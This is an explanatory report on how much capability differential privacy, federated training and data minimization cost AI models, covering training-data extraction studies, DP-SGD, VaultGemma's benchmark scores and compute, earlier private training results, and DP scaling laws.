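# What differential privacy, federated training and data minimization cost AI models in capability

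## What do the three protections do, and how is their cost measured?

Differential privacy, federated training and data minimization limit what the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can learn, or leak, about the people whose data it is trained on. Because all three restrict how a model may use data, people could easily conclude that a society that requires them must have weaker AI than one that doesn't.

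The three protections address a problem with how language models learn: a model trained to predict the next word of a text can store some of that text word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, demonstrated this on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, picked out passages to which it gave an unusually high probability, and checked 1,800 of them against the training data. More than 600 were verbatim copies. The most sensitive output gave a real person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. The person had put these details online as contact information for a software project, but GPT-2 could now produce them in a setting unrelated to the project.

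Other models do the same. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of Pythia, an open family of models, and prompted the models with the words that came just before each one. The 6.9-billion-parameter version completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest version tested completed 2.7%. Simple prompts also work. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) used 5,000 blank email headers to extract 374 distinct real addresses from GPT-J-6B. These models are all old, but researchers keep using them because their training data is public, and without the data nobody can tell a copied address from an invented one.

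### Differential privacy and the budget ε

Differential privacy (DP) makes the result of training depend very little on any single record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a certain record and the other lacks it. A randomized training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

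In differential privacy, the privacy budget ε (epsilon) caps the factor by which one record can change the probability of any training outcome, normally the whole trained model. A smaller ε means stronger protection. A second number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for rare events that escape the cap, and developers often set it below one divided by the number of records. The guarantee covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented, and holds whatever anyone later does with the model.

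A survey method from 1965 illustrates the formula. A researcher asks an embarrassing yes-or-no question, and each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads the respondent answers truthfully; on tails a second flip decides the answer. The probability of saying yes is therefore 3/4 for someone whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that people were willing to trust this scheme, even though its ε is above 1, which researchers often take as the upper limit of a "small" budget.

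For a trained model, the usual test is whether an attacker can tell that a given record was in the training set. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, assume a strong attacker who knows the training method and every other record. If the attacker starts from even odds, the share of "yes" guesses that are right is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), leaving δ aside. The limit is lower for an attacker who starts out thinking membership unlikely, and it follows from a version of Bayes' rule that *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019) sets out. The table gives both limits.

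| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Attacker's highest possible certainty, from even odds | The same, from a 1% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 97% |
| 1000 | about 10^434 times | no effective limit | no effective limit |

Budgets of 1 and 2 leave the attacker in substantial doubt, but at 8 the formula alone allows near-certainty. Actual training runs tend to be safer than the formula implies. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examined what share of true members an attacker could identify from a private image classifier while wrongly accusing 10% of non-members. The classifier's (ε, δ) pair alone puts the upper limit at 99.95%, but a full analysis of the same training run lowers it to 61%.

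Membership is also the easiest thing for an attacker to learn. Suppose the attacker instead wants a ten-digit phone number from one record and has no clues, so a guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. Exchanging one number for another amounts to removing a record and adding a different one, which doubles the ε that applies. At ε = 8, the chance of guessing correctly can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^16, or about nine million, to just under one in a thousand. At ε = 1000, the formula gives the phone number no protection.

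More complex training examples can resist reconstruction at a larger privacy budget. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) proved that no attack can accurately rebuild a training example as long as the budget is far below the example's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent values needed to describe it. They also built an attack on a simple model, private linear regression, that succeeds once the budget is far above the effective dimension. They measure the budget in ρ rather than ε, and a run with ρ = 800 has an ε of about 1000. A detailed photograph may well have an effective dimension above 800, so at ε = 1000 an attacker might learn that the photograph was in the training set but still be unable to reconstruct it.

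Comparing values of ε across studies takes care. Gomez and colleagues found that a method with ε = 8 and a very small δ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 and a larger δ. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (2023), runs with the same guarantee differed in how often attackers could reconstruct an example. Cyffers advises readers to consider the order of magnitude of ε and pay closer attention to what the guarantee covers.

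### What counts as one record

The formula protects one record, which can be a text sequence, a document, or everything that came from one user. The developer chooses what counts as a record, and this choice is called the privacy unit. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each person contributes exactly one text sequence, so protecting the sequence protects the person.

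Web text is harder to divide into units. VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with DP from the start, has a budget of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *VaultGemma* (2025) explains that data preparation can split one document over several sequences, and that a repeated sequence counts as a new unit each time. Anyone who appears in ten sequences therefore has a much weaker guarantee, because applying the inequality ten times turns a factor of e², about 7, into e^20, about 485 million. A developer can avoid this by making the user the unit, but then has to hide a larger contribution and so needs more noise.

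Privacy budgets also add up over time when a system keeps using the same person's data. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised a budget of 1 in its first deployment of differential privacy but allowed 16 per day, so after a few days the total was too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

### One update of DP-SGD

Nearly all neural networks with a DP guarantee come from a training method called DP-SGD. It modifies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method, which draws a batch of examples, works out from each one how the parameters should change to improve the prediction (the gradient), averages these gradients and moves the parameters a small step. DP-SGD does the following in each update:

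1. Draw a batch of examples at random.
2. Compute the gradient of every example separately.
3. Clip the gradients: shorten any whose length exceeds a fixed limit until it just meets the limit.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise from a bell curve to every coordinate of the average, and update the parameters with the result.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, and the noise is large enough to mask a change of that size. A separate program, the privacy accountant, calculates the total ε over all updates.

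A small example shows why batch size matters so much. Suppose a model has one parameter, the clipping limit is 1, and four examples have gradients of 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 5.0. Clipping reduces the last gradient to 1.0, so the four sum to 2.0. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to this sum and dividing by four gives an average gradient of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, half the size of that average.

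With 400 examples in the same proportions, the sum is 200, but the noise on it can stay at 1 because a single example still contributes at most 1. The average is again 0.5, and the noise on it is 0.0025, or half a percent of the signal. Adding examples does not reduce the error from clipping, however. Without clipping, the average would have been 1.5 in both cases, because the unusual examples would have counted in full.

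The noise multiplier is the amount of noise added to the sum, in units of the clipping limit. Dividing it by the batch size gives the noise-batch ratio, which is 0.25 in the small batch and 0.0025 in the large one. McKenna and colleagues use this ratio because it is a better predictor than the noise multiplier of how well the model will learn. For VaultGemma, with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 sequences, the ratio is roughly 1.2 in a million. But training adds noise to each of the model's billion parameters separately, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it reaches about 4% of the clipping limit.

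Larger batches take more computation and use each record more often, so they need a larger noise multiplier to keep the same ε. Beyond a certain point, the required noise grows as fast as the batch, so enlarging the batch stops helping and only more data or a larger ε will.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated training sends the model to where the data is stored, rather than collecting the data in one place. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard version, federated averaging, which was developed for phones. A central server coordinates the clients, which can be phones, hospitals or companies. In each round, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains it with ordinary SGD for one or more passes over its own data and sends back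 the updated parameters. The server then averages the clients' parameters, weighting each client's by its number of examples.

If a clinic with 100 records returns a value of 0.2 for a parameter and a hospital with 300 records returns 0.6, the new value is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5. The next round starts from this value.

McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images, and then averaged each pair. The average did clearly better on the full dataset than either network alone if the two had started from the same random parameters, but it was bad if they had started from different ones. Federated averaging meets this condition because every client starts a round from the same model. It also saved communication by letting clients do more work between exchanges, and needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a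 method in which clients send a single gradient each time.

### Data minimization in law

Data minimization is a legal duty that applies before any training begins. Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary in ..." of the processing. Neighboring rules reinforce this requirement. An organization must specify the purpose when it collects the data, keep the data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires, and be able to demonstrate that it complies.

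Data minimization has no equivalent of ε. How much data is "necessary" depends on the purpose, and a developer building a general-purpose language model can argue that almost any text serves it. The rules may also change. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the present definition of personal data and make AI training simpler, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). The talks that could make these changes law have not yet begun.

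McMahan and colleagues, citing a 2012 White House report, presented federated training as a direct application of data minimization because the server gets only the update it needs and can delete it after use.

### What each one leaves open

DP limits what the finished model reveals about any one unit. It does not stop the developer from holding or reading the raw data, or prevent that data from being stolen. It also does not hide patterns that hold across a whole population, because a model must learn those to be useful. Cyffers describes a harder case, in which the task is to predict something private, such as which advertisement a particular user will click. To be accurate, the model must then learn the same information that DP is supposed to hide.

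Federated training leaves the raw records with their owners, so there is no central store to steal. But the updates the owners send can reveal some of their data, and the finished model can memorize a phone number, as GPT-2 did. Encryption doesn't prevent leaks from the finished model either. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* notes that even a model trained entirely on encrypted data reveals what it has learned once people use its predictions.

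Data minimization is the only one of the three that can keep a fact out of the system entirely, but it provides no technical protection against extraction of the facts that do enter.

For this reason developers often combine them, most commonly by adding DP noise to federated updates. The size of ε then depends on whom the clients trust. If each client adds its own noise, developers can calculate either a local budget, which holds even against the server, or a central budget, which covers only the models that the server releases. Cyffers gives an approximation: if n clients each have the same local ε, the central ε is smaller by a factor of √n. With 10,000 phones, a local budget of 100 and a central budget of 1 can describe the same noise.

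### Four ways to state a cost

The capability cost of a protection is the gap in performance between a protected model and a comparable unprotected one. Researchers usually report it as lost accuracy, ideally with both models trained on the same data and with the same amount of computation. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* collects many such comparisons. In one study of chest scans, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.4% at ε = 8, and in one of brain scans it fell from 88% to 78% at ε = 5.6. Small gaps may have causes other than the protection. A study of tissue images in the same collection lists 82% accuracy without differential privacy, 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10. A higher ε means weaker protection, so privacy cannot explain why accuracy was lower at ε = 10 than at ε = 2.9.

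Another measure is how much more computation a protected model needs to reach a given accuracy. Computation is counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. McKenna and colleagues estimate the total for a training run as six times the product of the number of parameters, the batch size, the tokens per example and the number of updates. They found that well-chosen settings reduce computation by a factor of 5 to 100, but this compares private runs with each other, so it doesn't show how much computation privacy adds. The measure can also fail when a private model stops improving before it reaches the chosen accuracy, because no amount of additional computation will then close the gap.

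Extra data is a more natural measure of what DP requires, because each added person makes everyone else easier to hide. In the linear regression that Cairney-Leeming and colleagues analyze, the noise needed is inversely proportional to the number of records and to the square root of the privacy budget ρ. If ρ is a tenth as large, which is a stricter budget, keeping the noise the same therefore takes about 3.2 times as many records. The additional records must be new, so repeated passes over the old ones don't count.

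The last measure is years of lag, or how many years earlier unprotected models reached the protected model's performance. VaultGemma performs about as well on standard tests as unprotected models from roughly five years earlier. This figure is simple but easy to misread, because it depends on which older model is chosen for comparison and how fast the field was moving. It also does not predict how long catching up would take.

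### The choice of baseline

Each of these figures needs a baseline, the unprotected model or training run used for comparison. Cyffers cites an accuracy of around 90% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, against 39.2% for a model trained fully under DP with ε = 8. The 90% comes from the best unprotected model of any kind, which differs from the private one in more than the noise, so the gap of about 51 points is not due to privacy alone.

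Changing the baseline can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten hospitals could reach 90% accuracy by pooling their scans, 87% with federated training, and at best 80% working alone. Federated training then loses three points compared with pooling, but gains seven compared with the best hospital working alone. The second comparison is often the realistic one. *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* cites a finding that even algorithms approved for diagnosis are often based on fewer than 1,000 cases from a single center, because legal and ethical limits restrict the sharing of medical data. Similarly, the averaged digit reader of McMahan and colleagues beat both of the networks it was made from, but that result doesn't show whether it would have beaten one network trained on all 1,200 images.

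Defenders of DP also argue that it gives access to data that would otherwise be unavailable. Cyffers accepts that this may be true in practice, but objects to treating privacy merely as a way to collect more data, because people have a right to privacy for its own sake.

The right baseline depends on the question. A hospital that isn't allowed to share its scans should compare the federated model with one it could train on its own scans alone. Anyone who argues that a country with strict privacy rules will fall behind one without them has to compare the federated model with one trained on pooled data, because the country without those rules is allowed to train that model.

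## How much does a model lose when trained from scratch with differential privacy?

The clearest answer so far comes from VaultGemma, a model with about one billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google used DP-SGD throughout its pre-training, the initial, general training on a very large dataset. A common alternative is to apply DP only during fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. That leaves the pre-training data exposed, because a model that memorized a phone number from the web during pre-training can still reproduce it after private fine-tuning.

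### VaultGemma's scores

*VaultGemma* compares the model on seven standard tests with two unprotected ones, Google's Gemma 3 1B, released earlier in 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-2 1.5B from 2019. ARC-C and ARC-E consist of hard and easy school science questions, most with four possible answers. In HellaSwag the model picks the most likely of four continuations of a short description. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, with two options per question, and SIQA covers social situations, with three. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options.

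Raw scores on such tests understate the loss, because random guessing gets a quarter of the four-choice questions right, and always answering "yes" scores about 62% on BoolQ. The last column of the table corrects for this. On HellaSwag, for example, VaultGemma beats guessing by 14 points and Gemma 3 1B beats it by 36, so VaultGemma keeps 39% of the unprotected model's lead over guessing.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Share of Gemma 3 1B's lead over guessing that VaultGemma keeps |
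|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 (doubtful) | 11% |
| ARC-E | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 58% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 39% |
| PIQA | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 66% |
| SIQA | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given | 80% |
| BoolQ | 62 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | 28% |

On average, VaultGemma scores 14 points below Gemma 3 1B. The widest gap, 28.5 points, is on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts that may appear in only a few training sequences. The small gap on SIQA is weak evidence that little capability was lost, because Gemma 3 1B itself scores only 16 points above guessing on that test.

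VaultGemma shows no measurable ability on two of the tests, ARC-C and BoolQ. A model that guessed on all 1,172 ARC-C questions would usually score between 22.5% and 27.5%, and VaultGemma scored 26.45%. Its BoolQ score is what it would get by always answering yes. The BoolQ gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B is also uncertain, because Google's *gemma 3 270m* model card, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, lists Gemma 3 1B at 63.2%, not 68.75%. With the lower figure, neither model does much better than always answering yes, and BoolQ provides almost no information about how much capability a model loses when trained with differential privacy.

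Google's ARC-C score for GPT-2, 39.78%, looks like a mistake. *LaMini-LM* (2023), a study of small language models, lists 28.5% for the same model on a set of 1,172 ARC questions, though its PIQA score for GPT-2 agrees with Google's. The higher score is also implausible because GPT-J-6B, a later model with four times as many parameters, scored 36.0% in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) and 41.4% in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). If 28.5% is right, GPT-2 was about two points ahead of VaultGemma on ARC-C instead of thirteen, and both scored close to what guessing would produce.

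### The missing twin

Google describes Gemma 3 1B as VaultGemma's non-private counterpart, but the two differ in much more than the noise.

Google trained VaultGemma on the dataset it had assembled for Gemma 2, which contains 13 trillion tokens of mainly English text. Gemma 3 1B was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a different mixture, with more languages and some images, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 2 would be a better match for the data, but its smallest version has 2 billion parameters. The published comparison therefore lacks a one-billion-parameter model trained on the Gemma 2 data without noise.

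Some of the differences favor Gemma 3 1B. The most important is distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, so distillation probably explains part of the gap. VaultGemma could not have used an ordinary teacher trained on the same data, because the teacher's probabilities can pass traces of individual records to the student without any noise to hide them. The benefit lost by giving up such teachers is therefore arguably part of the loss from DP, though a developer could still use a teacher trained with DP.

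Other differences favor VaultGemma. All seven tests are in English, and VaultGemma was trained almost entirely on English text. It also processed far more text than Gemma 3 1B, as calculated below. A non-private twin trained on the same text for just as long might well beat Gemma 3 1B. If so, the table understates the loss from differential privacy.

VaultGemma can also take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, or a page or two of text, while Gemma 3 1B can take in about 32,000. This is because Google cut VaultGemma's training sequences to that length, which saves computation for the very large batches that DP-SGD needs. The limit rules out any task that involves a long document, but it makes little difference to the scores on the seven tests because their questions are short.

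### The cost in computation

In the training run described in *VaultGemma*, each update used an average of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 530 million tokens. To fit this many into one update, 2,048 of Google's AI chips each processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before the parameters changed. Over 100,000 updates, this works out to 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the 13-trillion-token dataset.

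The formula from the previous section (six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed) then gives the training compute:

6 × 10⁹ × 5.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The same formula gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs for Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma therefore used about 27 times as much computation and still did worse on every test. The estimate excludes the extra computation needed to clip each example's gradient when training VaultGemma and to run the teacher model when training Gemma 3.

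Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 270M gives a better estimate of the extra compute that privacy requires than the factor of 27, which comes from two models that do not perform equally well. Google released Gemma 3 270M in the same year as VaultGemma and trained it without differential privacy. It has about a quarter of VaultGemma's parameters, and Google's model cards list the same number of worked examples per test for both models.

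| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 26.45 | 29.0 |
| ARC-E | 51.78 | 57.7 |
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 40.9 |
| PIQA | 68.00 | 67.7 |
| BoolQ | 62.04 | 61.4 |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 15.4 |

The smaller model is clearly ahead on ARC-E and TriviaQA, and the two are close on the other four tests. Google trained the smaller model on 6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. VaultGemma used roughly 33 times as much computation and nearly four times as many parameters, and did slightly worse. The models' data and training recipes also differ, so the factor for DP alone could be well above or below 33. After training, a model with four times as many parameters also takes about four times as much computation to produce each word.

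### Is VaultGemma five years behind?

Google says VaultGemma is roughly five years behind, based on the comparison with GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-2's 1.5-billion-parameter version in November 2019, so the lag would strictly be closer to six years.

VaultGemma and GPT-2 are roughly level. They tie on ARC-E and BoolQ, and VaultGemma leads by five points on TriviaQA. With the ARC-C score corrected, GPT-2 is far ahead only on HellaSwag, where it leads by nine points. It also leads by 2.5 points on PIQA.

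VaultGemma also matches models newer than GPT-2. *Pythia* (2023) includes scores for two models from 2022, BLOOM 1.1B and OPT 1.3B. BLOOM got 67.2% on PIQA and 51.5% on ARC-E, almost the same as VaultGemma's 68.0% and 51.8%, which makes the lag only about three years. OPT did better than VaultGemma on both tests, with 71.7% and 57.0%. Against Gemma 3 270M, there is no lag in time, only a difference in size. "Five years" is fair for the comparison with GPT-2, but a different choice of model would have given anything from zero to six.

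The five-year comparison can also understate the loss. GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of text, which is about ten billion tokens if a token averages four characters. VaultGemma needed 1,300 times as much text to reach the same level. A developer with only GPT-2's data could not have matched GPT-2 while providing VaultGemma's level of protection, even with recent training methods. For an organization with a small dataset, the loss is therefore much larger than five years of progress.

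### What the guarantee leaves out

In return for these losses, VaultGemma has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model will answer questions about it much as if it had never been trained on that sequence, but it can generally supply facts that occur in many sequences.

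Developers would want this for general knowledge, such as the boiling point of water, which appears on thousands of pages. It is a problem for personal information that appears more than once. Google deliberately included some documents in the training data several times because it considered their sources especially good. Documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times, but a few documents could appear up to seven times. The web also contains many copies of the same text, and one person can appear in many different documents.

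As the previous section showed, the factor e^ε multiplies with every further sequence about the same person. The allowance for rare failures grows even faster: for k sequences it rises from δ to δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)). With VaultGemma's values, this gives:

| Sequences about one person | Largest change in probability | Allowance for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 times | 1 in 9 billion |
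| 2 | 55 times | 1 in 1 billion |
| 7 | 1.2 million times | 1 in 48,000 |
| 10 | 485 million times | 0.8% |
| 12 | 26 billion times | 46% |
| 13 | no limit | over 100% |

An outsider cannot calculate any privacy guarantee from VaultGemma's published ε and δ for a person whose data appears in 13 or more training sequences. Many people have written or appear in more than 13 pages' worth of web text. The limits calculated from ε and δ are worst-case, however, and a full analysis of the training run would probably give much better ones, as it did for the image classifier that Gomez and colleagues examined.

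Google says the user is a better privacy unit when the data allows it. Text collected from the web rarely does, because a page may have no named author and may describe people who didn't write it.

### The memorization test

Google also tested directly whether VaultGemma repeats its training data. The researchers took about one million samples from across the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. A perfect match counted as exact memorization, and a match with up to 10% of the text changed counted as approximate.

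VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy did, although the rate fell with each generation. VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe, so its result can't be due to the improvements in Gemma 3.

Zero matches in a million attempts makes a true rate above about three in a million unlikely for samples of this kind, but does not prove that the rate is zero. The test also provides little evidence about the gap in the guarantee, because it draws from all the training text rather than concentrating on the passages that occur most often, where memorization is most likely.

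The memorization test also doesn't show how much better VaultGemma protects personal information in practice. When Google ran the same test on the Gemma 3 models, which lack VaultGemma's protection, it found some memorized text but, as with VaultGemma, no personal information. A more informative test would be to prompt VaultGemma with the words that precede known email addresses and phone numbers, as Subramani and colleagues did with the Pythia models, because an attacker is more likely to try that than to sample at random.

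### Earlier attempts

VaultGemma's losses look more moderate beside earlier results. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021), Anil, Kumar and colleagues trained BERT-Large, a 340-million-parameter language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on 346 million sentence pairs from Wikipedia and a collection of books. With DP at ε = 5.36, the model filled in 60.5% of the hidden words correctly, compared with about 70% without DP.

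Anil and colleagues needed batches of about two million examples to get within that ten-point gap. With 32,768 examples per update, a batch size at which ordinary training reaches 70% accuracy, the private model reached only 38.5%. They kept the number of updates at 20,000 when they raised the batch size, so the private run processed about 91 times as many examples as an unprotected run that reaches 70%, and went through the dataset roughly 120 times. Loosening the privacy guarantee helped much less. With batches of 65,536, raising ε from 1.08 to 10.6 improved accuracy from 33.2% to 42.9%.

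Anil and colleagues also found that noise does damage by enlarging the model's parameters. Many layers of BERT rescale their outputs, so scaling up all of a layer's parameters by the same factor doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does shrink the gradients. Random noise tends to make the parameters larger with every update, so the gradients keep shrinking until the model almost stops learning. The researchers countered this by pulling the parameters toward zero at each update, much more strongly than in ordinary training.

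The protection was also narrower than a reader might assume from ε. Each record was a pair of sentences, at most 128 tokens long, so information about a person described in one paragraph could span several records. The researchers also chose the training settings through experiments without DP, and the stated ε does not account for what those experiments might reveal.

The loss was larger in image recognition. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), De, Berrada and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ImageNet and reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, a record at the time. The network was a variant of ResNet-50, and the standard ResNet-50 reaches 77% without privacy, according to *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023). Because the two networks are closely related, the gap of about 45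 points is a reasonable estimate of the accuracy lost to privacy. Cyffers cites a higher figure of 39.2% for the same ε, which is still only about half the accuracy reached without privacy.

De and colleagues did better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in only ten categories. Accuracy rose with the privacy budget, from 56.8% at ε = 1 to 65.9% at ε = 2, 73.5% at ε = 4 and 81.4% at ε = 8. Their methods included averaging the gradients of several altered copies of an image, such as shifted or mirrored versions, before clipping. Averaging gives the network a more reliable signal from each image, and it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because the copies all come from one record.

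The ImageNet result is poor partly because the dataset is small. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, while VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make up nearly 13 billion sequences, so each record is hidden among about 10,000 times as many others. With that much data, Google could use a stricter ε of 2 and still train a usable model.

De and colleagues also trained a network without privacy protection on billions of other images, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet with DP at ε = 8, which raised accuracy to 86.7%. Much of the later work on private image recognition used this method, which protects only the ImageNet data or whatever other dataset is used for fine-tuning.

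Few developers have gone back to large-scale training from scratch with differential privacy (DP). Sinha (2026), one of VaultGemma's developers, still cited that model as proof that DP works at production scale in the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pre-trained model. Apparently nobody had published a larger one by December 2026, so the cost of private pre-training at the size of today's leading models remains unmeasured.

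## Does the cost of differential privacy shrink with scale?

The capability lost to differential privacy shrinks as more people contribute data, provided the developer also uses enough computation to train on it. More computation by itself helps only up to a point, and adding parameters can make a private model worse. Developers training without differential privacy usually increase data, computation and parameters together and call all of it "scale", but the three have different effects on a private model.

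### Why more people means less noise

Suppose a developer has one million records, one per person, and draws 10,000 of them for each update. If the number of people doubles, the developer can draw 20,000 per update, and each person's chance of taking part stays at 1%. The same noise multiplier then gives the same ε over the same number of updates. But the noise on the average gradient is half as large, because the developer divides it by 20,000 instead of 10,000, though each update takes twice as much computation.

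Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found a simple approximation for this trade. When the noise multiplier σ is above about 2, ε depends almost entirely on one number,

η = (B/N) · √(S/2) / σ,

where N is the number of records, B the batch size and S the number of updates. It measures how far one record stands out from all the noise that training adds. The privacy budget is then roughly

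ε ≈ η² + 2η · √(ln(1/δ)).

Rearranging the formula for η gives the noise-batch ratio:

σ/B = √(S/2) / (η · N).

For a given ε and number of updates, the noise on the average gradient is inversely proportional to the number of records. Once σ exceeds 2, larger batches no longer reduce this noise.

With smaller batches, σ has to fall below 2 to keep the noise-batch ratio the same, and ε climbs far above the value the approximation gives. Sander and colleagues call this the "privacy wall" and estimate that the lowest multiplier that gives a meaningful ε is about 0.5. VaultGemma's multiplier of 0.61 is close to that limit. For its settings the approximation gives an ε of about 0.14, but the actual guarantee is 2, so its batches were too small to get the full benefit of 13 billion sequences. By the same approximation, batches of 23 million sequences instead of 518,000 would have cut the noise-batch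 ratio to about a fourteenth at the same ε. The run would also have needed about 45 times as much computation, and Google was short of computation rather than data.

### The theoretical rate

For a simpler class of problems, mathematicians know exactly how fast the error from privacy falls. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, studied convex problems, in which the loss has the shape of a bowl, so that training cannot get stuck in a local low point. They measured excess loss, the amount by which a trained model's average loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible value. Leaving out constants and the dependence on δ, the best achievable excess loss under differential privacy is of the order of

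1/√n + √d / (ε · n),

where n is the number of records and d the number of parameters. The term 1/√n is ordinary sampling error, which an unprotected method has as well. The term √d/(εn) is the cost of privacy.

Ten times as many records reduce the sampling error by a factor of 3.2 and the privacy error by a factor of 10. Privacy therefore accounts for a smaller share of the total error as the dataset grows, and that share becomes minor once the number of records is well above d/ε², where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, d/ε² is about a million records at ε = 1 and a hundred million at ε = 0.1.

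Adding parameters, by contrast, increases the privacy error. A hundred times as many parameters make it ten times as large. A better algorithm can't avoid this in general. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) proved that every private method does badly on some dataset at least a third of the time. The √d/(εn) term comes from that line of work.

Those are worst cases, though, and real data can be easier. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) gives conditions under which the error doesn't grow with the number of parameters. Roughly, the gradients must lie mostly along a few directions, so noise in the other directions does little damage. In its experiments, the gradients followed this pattern when large language models were fine-tuned. A model that starts from random parameters has much more to learn, so its gradients may spread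 across more directions.

Neural networks aren't convex either, so the formula at best indicates the direction of each effect, and measuring its size requires experiments.

### How McKenna and colleagues built their scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the resources that go into training it. Developers fit the law to many small training runs and use it to plan a large run. McKenna and colleagues at Google produced the first detailed scaling law for language models with differential privacy.

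They trained versions of BERT, the fill-in-the-hidden-word model that Anil and colleagues had used, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. The training text was BERT's usual 3.3 billion words, in sequences of 512 tokens. They used 18 noise-batch ratios, from 1 in 64 down to about 1 in 8 million, and also trained without noise. With noise, they tried three learning rates, which set the size of each update. They recorded the loss every 100 updates, up to 128,000.

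All these runs used batches of only 1,024 sequences. Training with every combination of ε, dataset size and batch size would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers assumed that the model's progress depends on the noise-batch ratio and hardly at all on the particular multiplier and batch size behind it. A multiplier of 1 with a batch of one million gives the same ratio as a multiplier of 0.5 with a batch of half a million, or a multiplier of about 0.001 with a batch of 1,024. The last combination offers no privacy but takes little compute, so the researchers could use small runs with very little noise in place of large private ones.

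The researchers then smoothed the measurements and used the formula L = E + A/T^α to extend each training curve beyond 128,000 updates. L is the loss after T updates, E is the level it approaches, and A and α describe how quickly it gets there. They interpolated between the curves to estimate the loss for any model size, number of updates and noise-batch ratio within the range of the experiments.

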